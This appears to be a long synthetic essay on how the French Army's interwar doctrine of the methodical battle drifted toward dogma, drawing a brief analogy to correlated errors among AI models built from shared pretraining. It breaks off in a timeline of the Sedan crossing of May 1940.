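# How Shared Military Doctrine Becomes Dogma, and How AI Models with Common Training Make the Same Mistakes

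## What a common doctrine is for, and when it becomes dogma

Military doctrine is the set of principles that an army teaches its members so that they read situations and act in roughly the same way. It is useful largely because it lets commanders leave details out of their orders. Suppose a division commander radios that the main effort, the army's term for the unit whose task matters most at that moment, is now the northern brigade. Without further instructions, the artillery staff give that brigade first call on the guns, the supply staff redirect fuel and ammunition to it, and the southern brigade expects less artillery support and fewer supplies. The US Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) uses a shift of main effort to illustrate this benefit of common teaching, because soldiers who know that most other priorities move with the main effort do not need the details.

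The obvious gains from a common doctrine are speed and brevity. It also helps a commander guess what the units on either side are doing, which matters most when the radio is dead. The historian Williamson Murray, quoted in *Military Air Power* (Westenhoff, 1990), wrote that commanders need shared assumptions to "know intuitively what others might be doing" under the pressure of combat. Common teaching helps the inexperienced too. For *What We Disagree About When We Disagree About Doctrine*, a study of how NATO officers use their manuals, the Danish army major Sjøgren (2023) spoke to a former brigade chief of staff who once had to run a river crossing for a whole division without ever having planned one. The officer followed the corps's standing procedures.

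Every short order, though, leaves a gap that the receiver fills from training. This does no harm when the training fits the situation, but when it does not, all the receivers are liable to fill the gap wrongly in the same way. No one's mistake then stands out, because their neighbours are making it too.

### Fuller's definition and Fuller's warning

NATO defines doctrine as the "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions" towards their objectives, and adds that it "is authoritative, but requires judgement in application". Sjøgren treats this as a variation on an older definition by the British general and theorist J. F. C. Fuller. In *The Foundations of the Science of War* (1926), Fuller described doctrine as the central idea of an army. He thought it had to rest on the principles of war to be sound, and be "elastic enough to admit of mutation in accordance with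 change in circumstances" to be effective. He considered it ultimately only common sense, by which he meant "action adapted to circumstances".

The NATO wording inherits a tension from Fuller between the authority of doctrine and the need for judgement. Fuller did not mean that officers should improvise. As Sjøgren points out, he believed that a student of history could find the principles of war much as a natural scientist finds laws, by forming a hypothesis, deducing its consequences and checking them against the facts. So one officer can stress authority and another judgement, and both can claim to be following the definition. Sloan (2012), in *Military Doctrine, Command Philosophy, and the Generation of Fighting Power*, uses the same wording to separate doctrine from orders. Both carry authority, but doctrine calls for judgement in its use.

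Fuller also warned that doctrine is "apt to ossify into a dogma". Lazy-minded officers would then be glad that their actions, however poor, "find justification in a book", a result he compared to suicide. Palazzo (2008) quotes this warning in *From Moltke to Bin Laden*, a paper for the Australian Army that questions whether armies still need doctrine.

Dogma is doctrine that people have stopped testing, that contrary evidence no longer changes, and that nobody may depart from. Armies know this danger and deny that their own doctrine is dogma. The British Army's *Army Doctrine Primer* (2011), since withdrawn, said that British doctrine "is not dogma" and that it taught readers how to think, not what to think. An army whose doctrine had become dogma could say the same, so outsiders need evidence they can observe.

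### Four marks of dogma

A doctrine can be wrong without being dogma. The historian Michael Howard, in a passage that the British Army reprinted, was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on, they had got it wrong. What mattered to him was their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment came. Defeat does not prove dogma either, or every losing army would count as dogmatic. Evidence of dogma has to date from before the battle, or at least from before its outcome was known.

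The clearest sign of dogma is that people explain away contrary evidence. James McDonough, an American writer on army manuals whom Palazzo quotes, reserved the word dogma for doctrine that "spurns new information in order to preserve the old order". The officers whom Sjøgren calls rationalists show a mild form of this habit, accepting new proposals only if they comply with existing doctrine. Sometimes there is no contrary evidence to explain away. Sjøgren retells Lynn Eden's 2004 study of American nuclear planning, in which early attempts to estimate fire damage faded away and planners went on calculating blast alone. Their handbooks and routines dealt with blast, and no event contradicted their predictions. Still, no army should rewrite its manual after every odd report. A fair test for dogma is whether an army's leaders can say what result would change their minds.

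The next sign of dogma is that planners design exercises that assume the doctrine they should test. A general told Sjøgren that if the situation required it, an armoured battalion commander must attack through a forest in single file, with 20 metres between tanks. The general had never seen a commander give such an order, because exercises follow scripts with fixed training objectives that do not allow for it. This matters more in armies than in most professions, because soldiers seldom practise real war and get most of their feedback from exercises. If planners base an exercise on the doctrine, success shows only that the troops have learned it. Sjøgren's main example is how the French validated their doctrine before the Second World War.

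Dissent may also become risky. The British Army's short sketch of France in 1940 describes how the methodical battle, a centrally controlled, step-by-step way of fighting, required strict obedience to orders from above and so stifled the initiative of junior commanders. This is suggestive, but obeying orders in battle differs from keeping quiet in peacetime. Better evidence would be what happened to officers who argued against doctrine in print or at the staff college. The pressure to conform need not come from a superior, either. In the NATO division that Sjøgren observed, a staff officer put the method above the commander's judgment, condemning an early attack as "an analytical breach" although the commander had ordered it and accepted the risk.

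The last mark of dogma is equipment that fits only the doctrine. Taken alone, it is the weakest of the four, because armies are supposed to buy equipment that suits their doctrine. Sloan holds that doctrine should define which weapons a force buys as well as how it trains and fights, and General Gordon Sullivan, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote much the same in 1992. This becomes a problem when the equipment leaves an army no other way to fight. An army can revise a manual in months but may need years to replace its vehicles and radios, so officers who no longer believe in the doctrine still have to fight by it. According to the British Army, the French had few radios in 1940 and relied on telephones and messengers. They may have equipped themselves for a slow battle run from the rear, or they may have been short of money, and only procurement papers could show the reason.

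### From manuals to shared frames

Officers' beliefs can differ a good deal from what is in the manual. Jackson (2013), in *The Roots of Military Doctrine*, treats doctrine as the most visible expression of a military's belief system, but allows that many of its members may not share those beliefs. Sjøgren followed the headquarters of a multinational NATO division through a one-year training cycle and never recorded a staff officer consulting written doctrine. The officers worked from standing procedures and memory. They also understood identical texts differently. In one exercise, a group was discussing how one brigade should follow another and take over its task. The officer leading the discussion removed the map, drew the manoeuvre on a whiteboard and asked whether everyone agreed on the principle. Another officer objected that the problem was a dense wood where the leading unit was blocking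 the roads.

Sjøgren studied one division that was still in training and held 33 interviews with commanders, staff officers and doctrine writers elsewhere, so the finding may not hold for national headquarters or armies at war. The finding does show that giving everyone the same book is not enough to make them think alike. An army can also share a way of thinking without a book. Palazzo argues that the British Army fought the First World War without a formal doctrine and relied on a common ethos instead.

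A shared frame could therefore lead officers to make the same mistakes. This frame is the set of assumptions that members of a group use to interpret what they see, whether written down or absorbed in training.

Correlated error is the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases more often than independent judges would be. If two judges each get one case in ten wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one case in a hundred. If both are wrong on five in a hundred, something links their mistakes, and a second opinion is worth much less than it seems. The link may be a shared frame, or it may be that some cases are hard for everybody.

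A monoculture is a population of decision-makers that rely on the same or very similar models, methods or components. The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of a single variety can kill them all. The term describes only the population's makeup, so whether its members fail together has to be measured separately.

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developer sets most of them in a first stage called pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts the values slightly to make the fragments that really came next more probable. Developers then adjust the resulting base model, for instance by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.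 A company may turn one base model into a chat assistant, a coding tool and several agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps. These products all start from the same values, and therefore from whatever the pretraining text got wrong or left out. Later adjustment may correct a given assumption or leave it untouched. Products from different base models can also share some of these errors and gaps if their developers collected much the same text.

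### Three claims that people run together

People who call an army's doctrine a dogma may mean that its members make the same mistakes, that they cannot correct themselves, or that an enemy can predict their mistakes. They often mean several of these at once, but each can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The British and Indian forces in Burma shared costly mistakes, but these were not dogma, because the forces corrected them. In 1942, by the British Army's account, they kept to the roads, set up linear defences and had no effective response when the Japanese went round them. Some battalions had trained for the Middle East. The Japanese drove them a thousand miles back into India. At first, units learned from their own experience or from lessons that circulated within their formations. In June 1943 an Infantry Committee began to analyse the lessons centrally,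 and manuals and a training system followed. The troops learned to patrol constantly, to defend in all directions, and to stay and fight when surrounded, with supplies coming by air. By May 1945 they had inflicted on the Imperial Japanese Army the worst land defeat in its history.

This kind of correction depends on someone having the job of looking for mistakes. After 1918 Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army, set up 57 committees and subcommittees with 400 officers. Their instructions, which Sloan reproduces, were to report what new situations the war had produced, how well pre-war views had worked in them, and which new problems were still unsolved. A group that shares a frame can run such an inquiry, and may even run it faster because its members understand one another's reports. The risk is that they leave out whatever they have learned, through that frame, not to notice.

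A shared doctrine can help an enemy predict what an army will do, but only as far as its officers follow it. In the foreword to Jackson's book, Thomas Hanson retells a story that circulated in the US Army in the 1980s, about a Soviet general who complained that it was impossible to plan against the Americans because they did not follow their own doctrine. Hanson calls the story a fable, and it is not evidence about Soviet planning, but the reasoning is sound. Anyone may read the US Army's primer, which carries no restriction on distribution, but an enemy might learn more by watching what American officers did last time. An attacker may find AI models easier to predict, since anyone who can use one copy of a model can experiment on it before turning to the others.

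No single kind of evidence settles all three claims. Manuals and archives can show what an army taught, who objected and what happened to the objection, so they are mainly evidence about self-correction. If Sjøgren is right, they are a poor guide to what officers did. Campaign records can show that several units misread the same event and how long they took to recover, but they seldom isolate the cause. A late counter-attack, for example, may result from a shared frame or from a cut telephone line. Checking whether other armies with a similar doctrine failed in the same way helps to identify the cause, though there are few cases and they differ in many other ways.

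Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much a given degree of correlation harms a group's judgement, but they need data to estimate the correlation itself. Controlled experiments are the best source because an experimenter can change what the judges have in common, keep everything else fixed and count the joint errors, although the tasks are much simpler than a war. Observing AI systems in use allows less control but captures real conditions. The most direct evidence that an adversary can foresee the error is a plan, written before the attack, that names the expected mistake, or an attack developed against one model that also works on others.

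## Manuals and archives: how the French Army settled on the methodical battle, 1919 to 1939

The French Army set out how it meant to fight the next war in a provisional Instruction on the tactical employment of large units, meaning divisions and anything bigger. The army kept this 137-page provisional text, dated 6 October 1921, for fifteen years, and the Ministère de la guerre printed a copy in 1930 as *Instruction provisoire du 6 octobre 1921 sur l'emploi tactique des grandes unités*. Robert Doughty notes in his 1974 article, *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, that people often called it the "Gospel of the Army".

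Doughty, an American officer turned historian, later wrote the standard book on French interwar doctrine, *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985). *Illuminating Strange Defeat and Pyrrhic Victory*, a survey of his career, reports that when he began, the usual explanations for the defeat of 1940 included conspiracy, destiny and divine disfavour. Doctrine was a better explanation, and historians could study it in the papers the army left behind, which show what the army taught and how many of its officers disagreed.

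### How the methodical battle worked

In the methodical battle, or *bataille conduite*, higher commanders decided beforehand where each unit would be and when, and the artillery did most of the killing.

In defence, the army held a continuous front, with no gaps between units for an attacker to slip through. If the enemy broke in, commanders were to move up reserves to seal the breach, a step known as colmatage, and only then counter-attack, rather than hit back at once with whatever troops were nearby. Kevin Passmore (2026) describes this sequence as the core of the defensive doctrine in *Au contact*, a study of French infantry tactics based on the army's archives. Moving reserves and guns takes time, so the method works only if the attacker also has to pause, as attackers usually did in 1918.

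Attacks followed a maxim of General Philippe Pétain, who took command of the French armies in May 1917, that the artillery conquers and the infantry occupies (Theatrum Belli, *23-25 octobre 1917 : bataille de la Malmaison*). The guns first shelled the defenders. Then the infantry, supported by tanks, moved up behind the barrage to a line fixed in advance and halted while the gunners prepared their next targets or brought their guns forward. When the gunners were ready, the infantry made another short advance. *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018) describes units moving obediently between such lines on a strict timetable. In principle, even a battalion that found nobody in front of it had to wait.

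This dependence on artillery led to centralized control. Campbell and McIntyre report that corps headquarters and higher commands kept the long-range artillery under their own command, and that observers did not have to accompany the units they supported. This made it easier to mass fire on a target chosen hours earlier but harder to hit one that had just appeared.

The doctrine allowed for attacks. Doughty describes a plan for the whole war in which France would let Germany strike, stop the blow, and then begin limited attacks with massed infantry, tanks and artillery. Officers did not need a defeat to see where the method might fail. Theatrum Belli's *L'héritage tactique de la Première Guerre mondiale* quotes a Major Bouchacourt, who warned that planning in too much detail neglects the unforeseen, and that the troops would soon face a complete upheaval of the arrangements.

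### Why it was a reasonable answer

French infantry attacked boldly in August 1914, in mass and without reconnaissance or artillery support, and suffered heavy losses. By the end of the war more than 4 per cent of the population was dead. Pétain, who took over after failed offensives and mutinies, had better results with caution. In 1918 German assault regiments exhausted themselves in French defences layered in depth, and what Passmore calls good average French units secured the victory. Pétain was also interested in the management theories of Henri Fayol and F. W. Taylor, in which subordinates pass orders down and each worker performs a few limited tasks. In 1920 and 1921, as the designated wartime commander, he put these lessons into the Instruction and its accompanying manuals.

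Parliament then kept shortening the training of the men who would have to apply this doctrine. It cut conscript service from three years to two in 1921, to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928. Lieutenant-Colonel Gué (2019), in *L'entraînement de l'armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »*, adds a further cut to ten months in 1932, before Parliament restored two years in 1935. The army was also small. In *The French Army in 1936*, an article from the period reposted by a history blog in 2018, a French general counted 320,000 men under arms at home in 1935. Another 210,000 served overseas, including 100,000 North Africans who could also fight in Europe. Doughty notes that French law described the home army as a training force rather than a fighting one. The fighting army would form only on mobilisation and would consist mostly of reservists, some of them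 in their forties. Generals therefore had good reason to give these men simple tasks in battle.

Eugenia Kiesling argues in *Arming Against Hitler* (1996) that this reserve system was central to French doctrine. On Kiesling's account, the generals fitted their doctrine to briefly trained reservists and their part-time officers because that was the army they had, not simply because they misunderstood modern war. Gué describes how this could turn into wishful thinking: the high command knew that its troops lacked training, and convinced itself that running the battle methodically would make up for it.

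Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997), questions whether short service had to lead to this doctrine. Politicians on the left wanted short service because they feared that a professional army might turn against the Republic. Officers then interpreted the law through the army's own culture, in which a man with one year's training could hold a position under close supervision but could not be trusted to manoeuvre. So short service led to the doctrine only because French officers held a belief about soldiers that another army might not have shared. The historian Douglas Porch disputes this account.

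The dates fit Kier's explanation only in part. When Pétain's Instruction came out, conscripts still served two years, so one-year service cannot have produced it. But the distrust Kier describes did exist early on. The infantry regulations divided each platoon into three combat groups, each built around a light machine gun and often led by a non-commissioned officer (NCO). In 1925, five of the eight senior corps commanders the army consulted opposed these groups because they thought reserve NCOs could not lead them. A commission overruled the generals but promised that strict rules would prevent improvisation.

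Short service may explain better why the army tightened control afterwards. The infantry regulations of 1929 again warned against initiative as one-year service was coming in, and the texts became less strict after Parliament restored two-year service. But new weapons and a new German manual also arrived in the mid-1930s, so the longer service may not have been the cause.

### School, concrete, tanks and radios

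André Beaufre, later a general, attended the staff college from 1927 to 1929. In his recollection, quoted in Lieutenant-Colonel Franc's *L'évolution de la doctrine*, the instructors reduced war to tables of men, shells, tonnes, delays and losses per kilometre of front. Beaufre found this convenient, even reassuring, but "fundamentally false". A little thought about Russia, Salonika or Palestine would have shown this, but the French army had no interest in those secondary fronts.

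Beaufre published these memoirs in 1965, with hindsight, so a complaint from before the war is stronger evidence. Franc cites one from Charles de Gaulle, who as a captain in 1924 had disliked the same college's dogmatism. In a 1932 book, de Gaulle hoped that French military thought would resist the age-old attraction of "the absolute and of dogmatism".

The army's research into the last war was narrow too. Campbell and McIntyre find nothing to match the German committees under Seeckt, only studies of a few battles of 1918 that France had won. The British tank attack at Cambrai in November 1917, which broke the German line but lacked the reserves to exploit the success, was not among them. Doughty's own book seems more favorable to the army. KKrVA's *The seeds of disaster* (2019), a review from the Swedish academy of war sciences, describes the French as open to debate and criticism, willing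 to experiment, and aware that tanks would matter. Another review, History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, attributes their trouble to the assumption that the next war would resemble the later stages of the last one. The two descriptions are compatible, because an army can experiment honestly with a faster tank without questioning that assumption.

The Maginot Line, the chain of forts on the German frontier, made the army's preference for control hard to undo. Planners had debated whether to build many small blockhouses or a few huge underground works. Passmore found that the frontier defence committee feared blockhouses because the men would fight in "little fractions" linked only by field telephones, whereas officers in a large fort could always watch their men. From 1933 the army converted some field regiments into fortress regiments, which had more machine guns but were less mobile.

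For years the army bought so few tanks that it is harder to show it chose them to suit the doctrine. Garraud (2005), in *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*, finds only small production runs before 1935, including 160 Renault D1 tanks and 120 tracked reconnaissance vehicles. In June 1936 the army had 34 tanks that counted as modern. Pay and running costs took most of a small budget. The Maginot Line cost 5.5 billion francs, almost double the original estimate, but only about a twelfth of the roughly 65 billion France spent on rearmament from 1936 to 1940. Gué reverses the usual explanation and argues that old equipment and a lack of large manoeuvres shaped the army's thinking, so officers failed to grasp what engines and radios could do.

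Doctrine had more influence on how the army organised its tanks. J. E. Estienne, the artillery officer who founded the French tank force, wanted to use tanks in mass. Theatrum Belli's *La problématique des chars en France* blames believers in the continuous front, at the general staff and the staff college, for fighting these ideas, and adds that the drafters of the 1921 Instruction refused to change their position. In 1922 Estienne called for a simple kind of armoured division. The high command soon abolished the separate tank headquarters and put tanks under the infantry. General Doumenc asked for large armoured units in 1927, also without success. Gamelin, who became chief of staff in 1931, thought he could attach tank battalions to other divisions as needed. He accepted the principle of heavy armoured divisions only in September 1936. By May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany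 on the western front, but it had spread many of them among its armies in separate battalions.

De Gaulle's proposal may have made this worse. In *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards the Professional Army", 1934), he called for six armoured divisions with 100,000 volunteers who could strike as soon as war broke out. Doughty argues that this tied tanks to professional soldiers and to attacking first, both of which French republicans traditionally distrusted. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called such a force a "menace to peace". The debate became one about what kind of army a republic should have, and France rejected large armoured formations without properly considering what they could do. If Doughty is right, political distrust as well as army doctrine stood in the way of these formations.

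The well-known evidence on radios is thin. Campbell and McIntyre state that the army spent 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, and explain that a slow battle needed only telephones and messengers. For the figure they cite one page of Robert Forczyk's popular history *Case Red* (2017), and they give neither a sum in francs nor the budget the percentage refers to, so it is best treated as an unverified illustration. Their article is also inaccurate elsewhere, for instance in calling General Gamelin a field marshal. Even if the figure is correct, it does not show whether doctrine or lack of money kept radios scarce, because most of the budget went on pay and running costs until 1935. Campbell and McIntyre cite no procurement papers that would settle the question.

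### The Instruction of 1936

General Maxime Weygand, who succeeded Pétain in 1931, consulted senior officers about the 1921 text and found widespread dissatisfaction with its rigidity, but his revision came to nothing. Gamelin, whose reply to the consultation had impressed Weygand, succeeded him in January 1935 and saw a new version through to completion.

French officers also had to worry about a new German manual, the *Truppenführung* of 1933–34, which told soldiers to use initiative within the limits of their mission. In 1935 French military intelligence compared how the smallest French and German units fought. The French group laid down a curtain of fire with its machine gun, while the German one had more riflemen, saved ammunition and probed for weak points.

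Passmore concludes that the 1936 text kept Pétain's compromise between delegated command and tight rules but moved it towards initiative. It still called for methodical preparation against a solidly established front, but stated that where the enemy was less settled, "sudden and brutal action is more important than minute preparation". This was a real change from 1921, because the commander now had to judge how settled the enemy was before choosing a method. The new text also covered large motorised units and light mechanised divisions.

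Other writers read the same Instruction differently. Campbell and McIntyre think it became more restrictive. They report that the drafting commission accepted a faster rhythm of battle but saw no reason to change the army's philosophy of command. Gué cites it for the view that the highest level of command should run the battle, and notes that it has only four pages on aviation. Franc sees its main idea as beginning on the defensive behind a continuous front, then regaining the initiative through brutal counter-attacks with powerful reserves, including armoured units.

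These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a text can allow a colonel more freedom against a weak enemy and still leave the general in charge of the battle as a whole. Passmore's case for a shift is the best supported because it rests on the text's wording and the arguments behind it, whereas Campbell and McIntyre do not point to a passage that became stricter. But Passmore accepts that the revision did not remove the army's preoccupation with command. In 1939 a commentator in the newspaper *La France militaire* regretted that the drafters had not recognised that speed and surprise were "inversely proportional to centralisation".

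The infantry went further, through open debate. In 1935 an elderly general complained in the *Revue d'infanterie* that combat groups put poorly educated men in charge of weapons too complicated for them. The high command allowed officers to reply, and the two batches of replies that Passmore cites fill about 180 pages. Some backed the general, but most, especially captains and lieutenants, answered that no lieutenant could direct a whole platoon by whistle, voice and gesture, and that the group needed some autonomy. The regulations of 1938 and 1939 followed the majority. One commentator called them a "complete re-working", because junior officers now had to think about how to carry out an order and could modify it.

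Some of these manuals, however, appeared only months before the war, and the reservists who had to apply them had trained under older ones.

### What happened in the outposts

Passmore also studied what soldiers did in the advance posts in front of the Maginot Line between September 1939 and May 1940. This period is known as the phoney war, but Passmore estimates that at least 1,385 French soldiers died in action on the German frontier. Nearly all the regular infantry divisions served a turn there.

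Practice soon departed from the rules. Regulations prohibited light machine guns on night patrols, but patrols often carried them anyway. More seriously, units created special patrol groups, the *corps francs*. Pétain had opposed elite units, preferring to spread the best men through the army. Colonel Léon Legros, in a division of older reservists, acknowledged that only the high command could formally establish such groups, but ordered each battalion to form one anyway. Each group was to have an officer, three NCOs and twelve volunteers, on a German model known from captured documents. A reserve officer in another regiment wrote home that orders never came from above but were "suggested, sometimes imposed, by us".

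One ambush shows how far some units had moved away from the conducted battle. In late December, Lieutenant Guilbert saw a German patrol heading for an empty observation post, and the next day he set a trap with three small groups. The Germans came from an unexpected direction and ran into Sergeant Cusin's group, which killed one, hit another and captured an officer. Guilbert had planned the operation but let his subordinates react as they saw fit. Senior commanders congratulated the team.

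The generals disagreed about how to conduct raids. Alphonse Georges, Gamelin's deputy on the north-eastern front, wanted to approve every raid in advance. Gaston Prételat, who commanded the army group on the Maginot Line, objected that this stifled initiative, and asked to submit several scenarios beforehand so that local commanders could act quickly. Gamelin wanted elite groups, but Prételat disliked them. In December Georges reported that the Germans had taken 118 prisoners since the start of November and the French 17. He reluctantly ordered the creation of corps francs, and Prételat set about forming one in each battalion.

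Old habits persisted. The following April, a captain improvised an outflanking move. The group making it became trapped in a minefield, and at least ten men died. Prételat criticised the captain for losing sight of the operation's "prepared mechanism".

At the outposts, a shared stereotype of the Germans also led many people into the same mistake, though it did not come from the manual. In October soldiers wrote home that fanatical Germans advanced in close order, shouting for Hitler, and died in their thousands. By December the letters still described fanatics, but now they were daring infiltrators who hooted like owls to signal to one another. Only five of the thirteen German divisions that patrolled the area were ready even for limited combat. Colonel Jean Manhès reported that most raids were imaginary, and that in a month the Germans had come closer than 600 metres only three times. Most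 field commanders nevertheless thought the Germans superior, and this exaggeration helped get the corps francs accepted, which was a departure from French doctrine.

Passmore's study corrects the picture of an obedient army, but its evidence concerns platoons and patrols. The methodical battle was mainly a doctrine for divisions, corps and armies, and a lieutenant's freedom to set an ambush does not show that a corps commander would counter-attack before sealing a breach. The study also leaves out the B divisions, formed from older reservists, that were at Sedan when the Germans broke through there in May 1940. Only seven of the eighteen B divisions served in the outposts it examines.

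### The four marks, one by one

At least at the top, French leaders explained away contrary evidence. The staff college dismissed the mobile fronts as secondary, and the 1936 commission accepted faster machines but kept the old way of commanding. According to Gué, the high command was poorly placed to learn from Germany's victory in Poland and favoured rigid defence more than ever. The best-known example, a 1938 map exercise, is better discussed with Sedan. Lower down, evidence could still change minds. Lieutenants' arguments led to changes in the infantry regulations, and a count of prisoners led to a change in patrol policy within weeks.

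The exercises are the most damaging part of the record. Gué finds that the army held few large manoeuvres between the wars and gave the officers taking part little room for initiative. It held none in 1936. In autumn 1937 it planned to test a light mechanised division, a motorised infantry division and an armoured division together, but the equipment was not ready. It postponed the armoured trial until 1938 and then cancelled it. Even if nobody rigs the exercises, an army that hardly ever exercises its large units gets few results that could count against its doctrine, however its generals would have interpreted them.

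The evidence on whether the high command stifled dissent is mixed. Campbell and McIntyre report that in 1935 Gamelin made the high command the sole arbiter of doctrine, and that serving officers then needed its approval for every article, lecture and book. There were signs of caution before that rule. Captain Lucien Souchon's attack on the army appeared anonymously in 1929, and Franc describes a leaden cover over all military thought in the 1920s. Yet de Gaulle published under his own name in 1934, Émile Alléhaut published another critical book in 1935, and the *Revue d'infanterie* debate took place under Gamelin. Officers joined that debate with the high command's permission, however, and it concerned small groups of infantry, a safer subject than how generals should command. Franc names two lieutenant-colonels whose careers suffered decades later because they questioned nuclear doctrine,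 but names no interwar army officer whose career suffered for dissent. The interwar critic whom Franc describes as sidelined was a naval officer, Admiral Castex, who had accused Admiral Darlan of lacking long-term strategic vision. Records of what Gamelin's censors rejected would be better evidence than either the rule or the debate.

Equipment tied the army to its doctrine, most clearly in the fortress regiments. Four months before the war, Prételat proposed turning them into field units with transport and lighter weapons. Most of their colonels objected that the change would upset carefully prepared fire plans at a dangerous moment, and the army dropped the idea. Their objection was reasonable, which makes this kind of rigidity hard to escape. Equipment also limited patrols. The army had stopped developing a submachine gun in the 1920s and began mass production only in May 1940, so some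 corps francs used German ones that had come from Spanish republican refugees. The case is weaker for tanks and radios, because lack of money explains much of what the army went without before 1935.

The methodical battle came closest to dogma in the command of large formations, where the army had few realistic tests and the most to rebuild if it changed its approach. In infantry tactics, it remained a doctrine that officers were revising.

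### How alike did the army think?

Franc denies that doctrine was to blame for the defeat of 1940 in a paper on the French defence ministry's website. He wrote it for the magazine *Le Casoar*, so it is one officer's argument and not an official finding. Franc argues that Gamelin did not follow the doctrine. The 1936 Instruction called for a continuous front with strong reserves behind it, but Gamelin's plan sent the army 200 kilometres forward into Belgium and the Netherlands and committed all the available reserves at the outset, leaving none to meet a surprise elsewhere. In the doctrine's favour, Franc also writes that the Americans trained by the French text in 1942 because they had none of their own. This is doubtful, as the US Army had issued its own field service regulations in 1941.

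The argument about the reserves is strong, and Gué largely agrees with it. In early 1918 the French had kept about 40 of some 100 divisions free to intervene, and had put training first. Their successors copied the method without the reserves or the emphasis on training. But Gué, writing for the army's own heritage office, still lists doctrine among the army's weaknesses, and thinks that Gamelin's plan made those weaknesses critical. Franc explains why the French had so few troops left to close a gap in the line, but not how commanders behaved once a gap had opened.

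Philippe Garraud's work shows how difficult it is to attribute France's defeat to one cause. In *The Strategic Effects of Defensive Ideology* (2004), he attributes it to the military ideas that had shaped French defence policy. But in the title of another article from the same year, which Passmore cites, he calls the "defensive doctrine" too simple and partial an explanation. Drawing on that article, Passmore observes that the victorious British, American and Soviet armies also relied heavily on artillery, with infantry and tanks in support. An army with enough time and reserves could therefore fight methodically and still win.

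The archives show that French officers did not all think alike. They argued about combat groups in the 1920s and about elite units while the Germans were attacking. The staff college taught war by tables, but by 1939 it had also reportedly embraced radiesthesia, the use of a pendulum to detect troop movements. Prételat circulated a list of practitioners, and one captain used the method from his quarters to check the position of machine guns.

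A narrower claim does hold up. Senior officers who disagreed about almost everything else all distrusted improvisation by half-trained men. Pétain wrote that distrust into the rules, and the corps commanders of 1925 wanted them to go further. According to Gué, even Gamelin, who pushed for the corps francs, thought the highest level of command should conduct the battle. This was fully a shared frame, and it concerned the decisions that would matter most if the front broke.

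French commanders also shared equipment and a command structure. Two divisional commanders could disagree about the 1936 Instruction and still depend on the same kind of field telephones, mostly horse-drawn guns, and a corps headquarters that controlled the heavy artillery. If both reacted late to a breakthrough, they might have misread it in the same way, or one might have understood it at once but been unable to move.

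## Campaign records: Sedan and Gembloux, May 1940

Two French generals responded too late to the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan. General Lafontaine's 55th Infantry Division lost the river bank on 13 May 1940. General Flavigny, a corps commander, arrived the next day with an armoured division that should have helped to retake it. Historians can follow both men almost hour by hour and ask at each point whether the generals misread the battle or could not move. About 100 kilometres to the north, French troops using the same manuals stopped two German armoured divisions at Gembloux, in Belgium.

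### A plan for one attack, and a warning about another

When the Germans invaded on 10 May, the best French and British troops set off for Belgium. General Gamelin, now the Allied supreme commander, expected the main German attack on the open Belgian plain and planned to meet it well forward. His first plan, of September 1939, took the Allies to the river Escaut. In November he moved the line 65 to 95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which sent the French Seventh Army past Antwerp into the Netherlands. Under the first plan, much of that army had stayed in reserve near Reims. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) traces these changes largely to Gamelin's worry about troop numbers. By advancing, he hoped to add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to the Allied line and to keep the British in the fight.

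General Georges objected that the variant took away his reserves and that the Germans might strike at the centre instead. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question. The centre was the Ardennes, a hilly forest with poor roads, with the Meuse behind it. Two armies made up largely of weaker divisions held that stretch of the river.

In 1938 General Prételat, then commander-designate of the Second Army, ran an exercise in which seven German divisions, four of them motorised, and two tank brigades attacked through the Ardennes. The defence collapsed. Prételat concluded that the Germans could reach the Meuse in 60 hours and cross it in one more day. The general staff's usual estimate for reaching the river was two weeks.

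Prételat was almost exactly right. The Germans reached the Meuse about 57 hours after they invaded, and their infantry began crossing on the afternoon of 13 May, roughly a day later. (Some accounts give 57 hours for the crossing itself, but the dates rule that out.)

The exercise had little effect. The defeat was so complete that officers wondered whether publishing the result would harm morale, and Prételat's critics accused him of pessimism. He planned improvements to the frontier defences in April 1939, but the army had hardly started on them when war broke out. That autumn it approved more fortifications, but a hard winter then stopped the pouring of concrete. Sedan had 42 bunkers in September 1939. By 10 May the army had added another 61, most of them unfinished, and had given the 55th Division 422 mines.

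Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament who toured the sector in March 1940, also warned Gamelin and the war minister that its defences were "rudimentary, not to say embryonic", as Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* recounts. In April General Huntziger, who by then commanded the Second Army, asked for four more divisions to work on the defences but did not get them. But on 7 May Huntziger still did not believe the Germans would attack at Sedan. General Grandsard, the corps commander there, expected the main blow upstream at Mouzon.

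This comes close to explaining away contrary evidence, one of the marks of dogma, but it is not a clear case. A map exercise can show that an attack is possible without showing that it is likely. The historian Douglas Porch pointed out in a 1990 article, republished by HistoryNet, that the Germans' own war games suggested an attentive enemy could easily block the move. The Breda variant is harder to excuse. With an army in reserve near Reims, Gamelin could have recovered from being wrong about the Ardennes. He gave up that reserve two years after the exercise, over the objection of the general who would have needed it.

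### Lafontaine's night

The 55th was one of the B divisions, and most of its men were over 30. It had spent the winter on building work, and its companies had moved so often that only a few of the nine at the front knew their positions. When one lieutenant held firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, the army locked him up for 15 days.

On 13 May German aircraft bombed the sector for eight hours. They caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunkers by direct hits, but they cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and broke the gunners' nerve. That afternoon the infantry of General Heinz Guderian's three panzer (armoured) divisions began to cross the Meuse in rubber boats.

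| Time | Germans across the Meuse | French response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May, about 16:00 | First infantry | Reserves start towards the ridge at Bulson, south of Sedan |
| About 19:00 | Infantry only | A false report of tanks near Bulson starts a panic, and much of the 55th Division flees |
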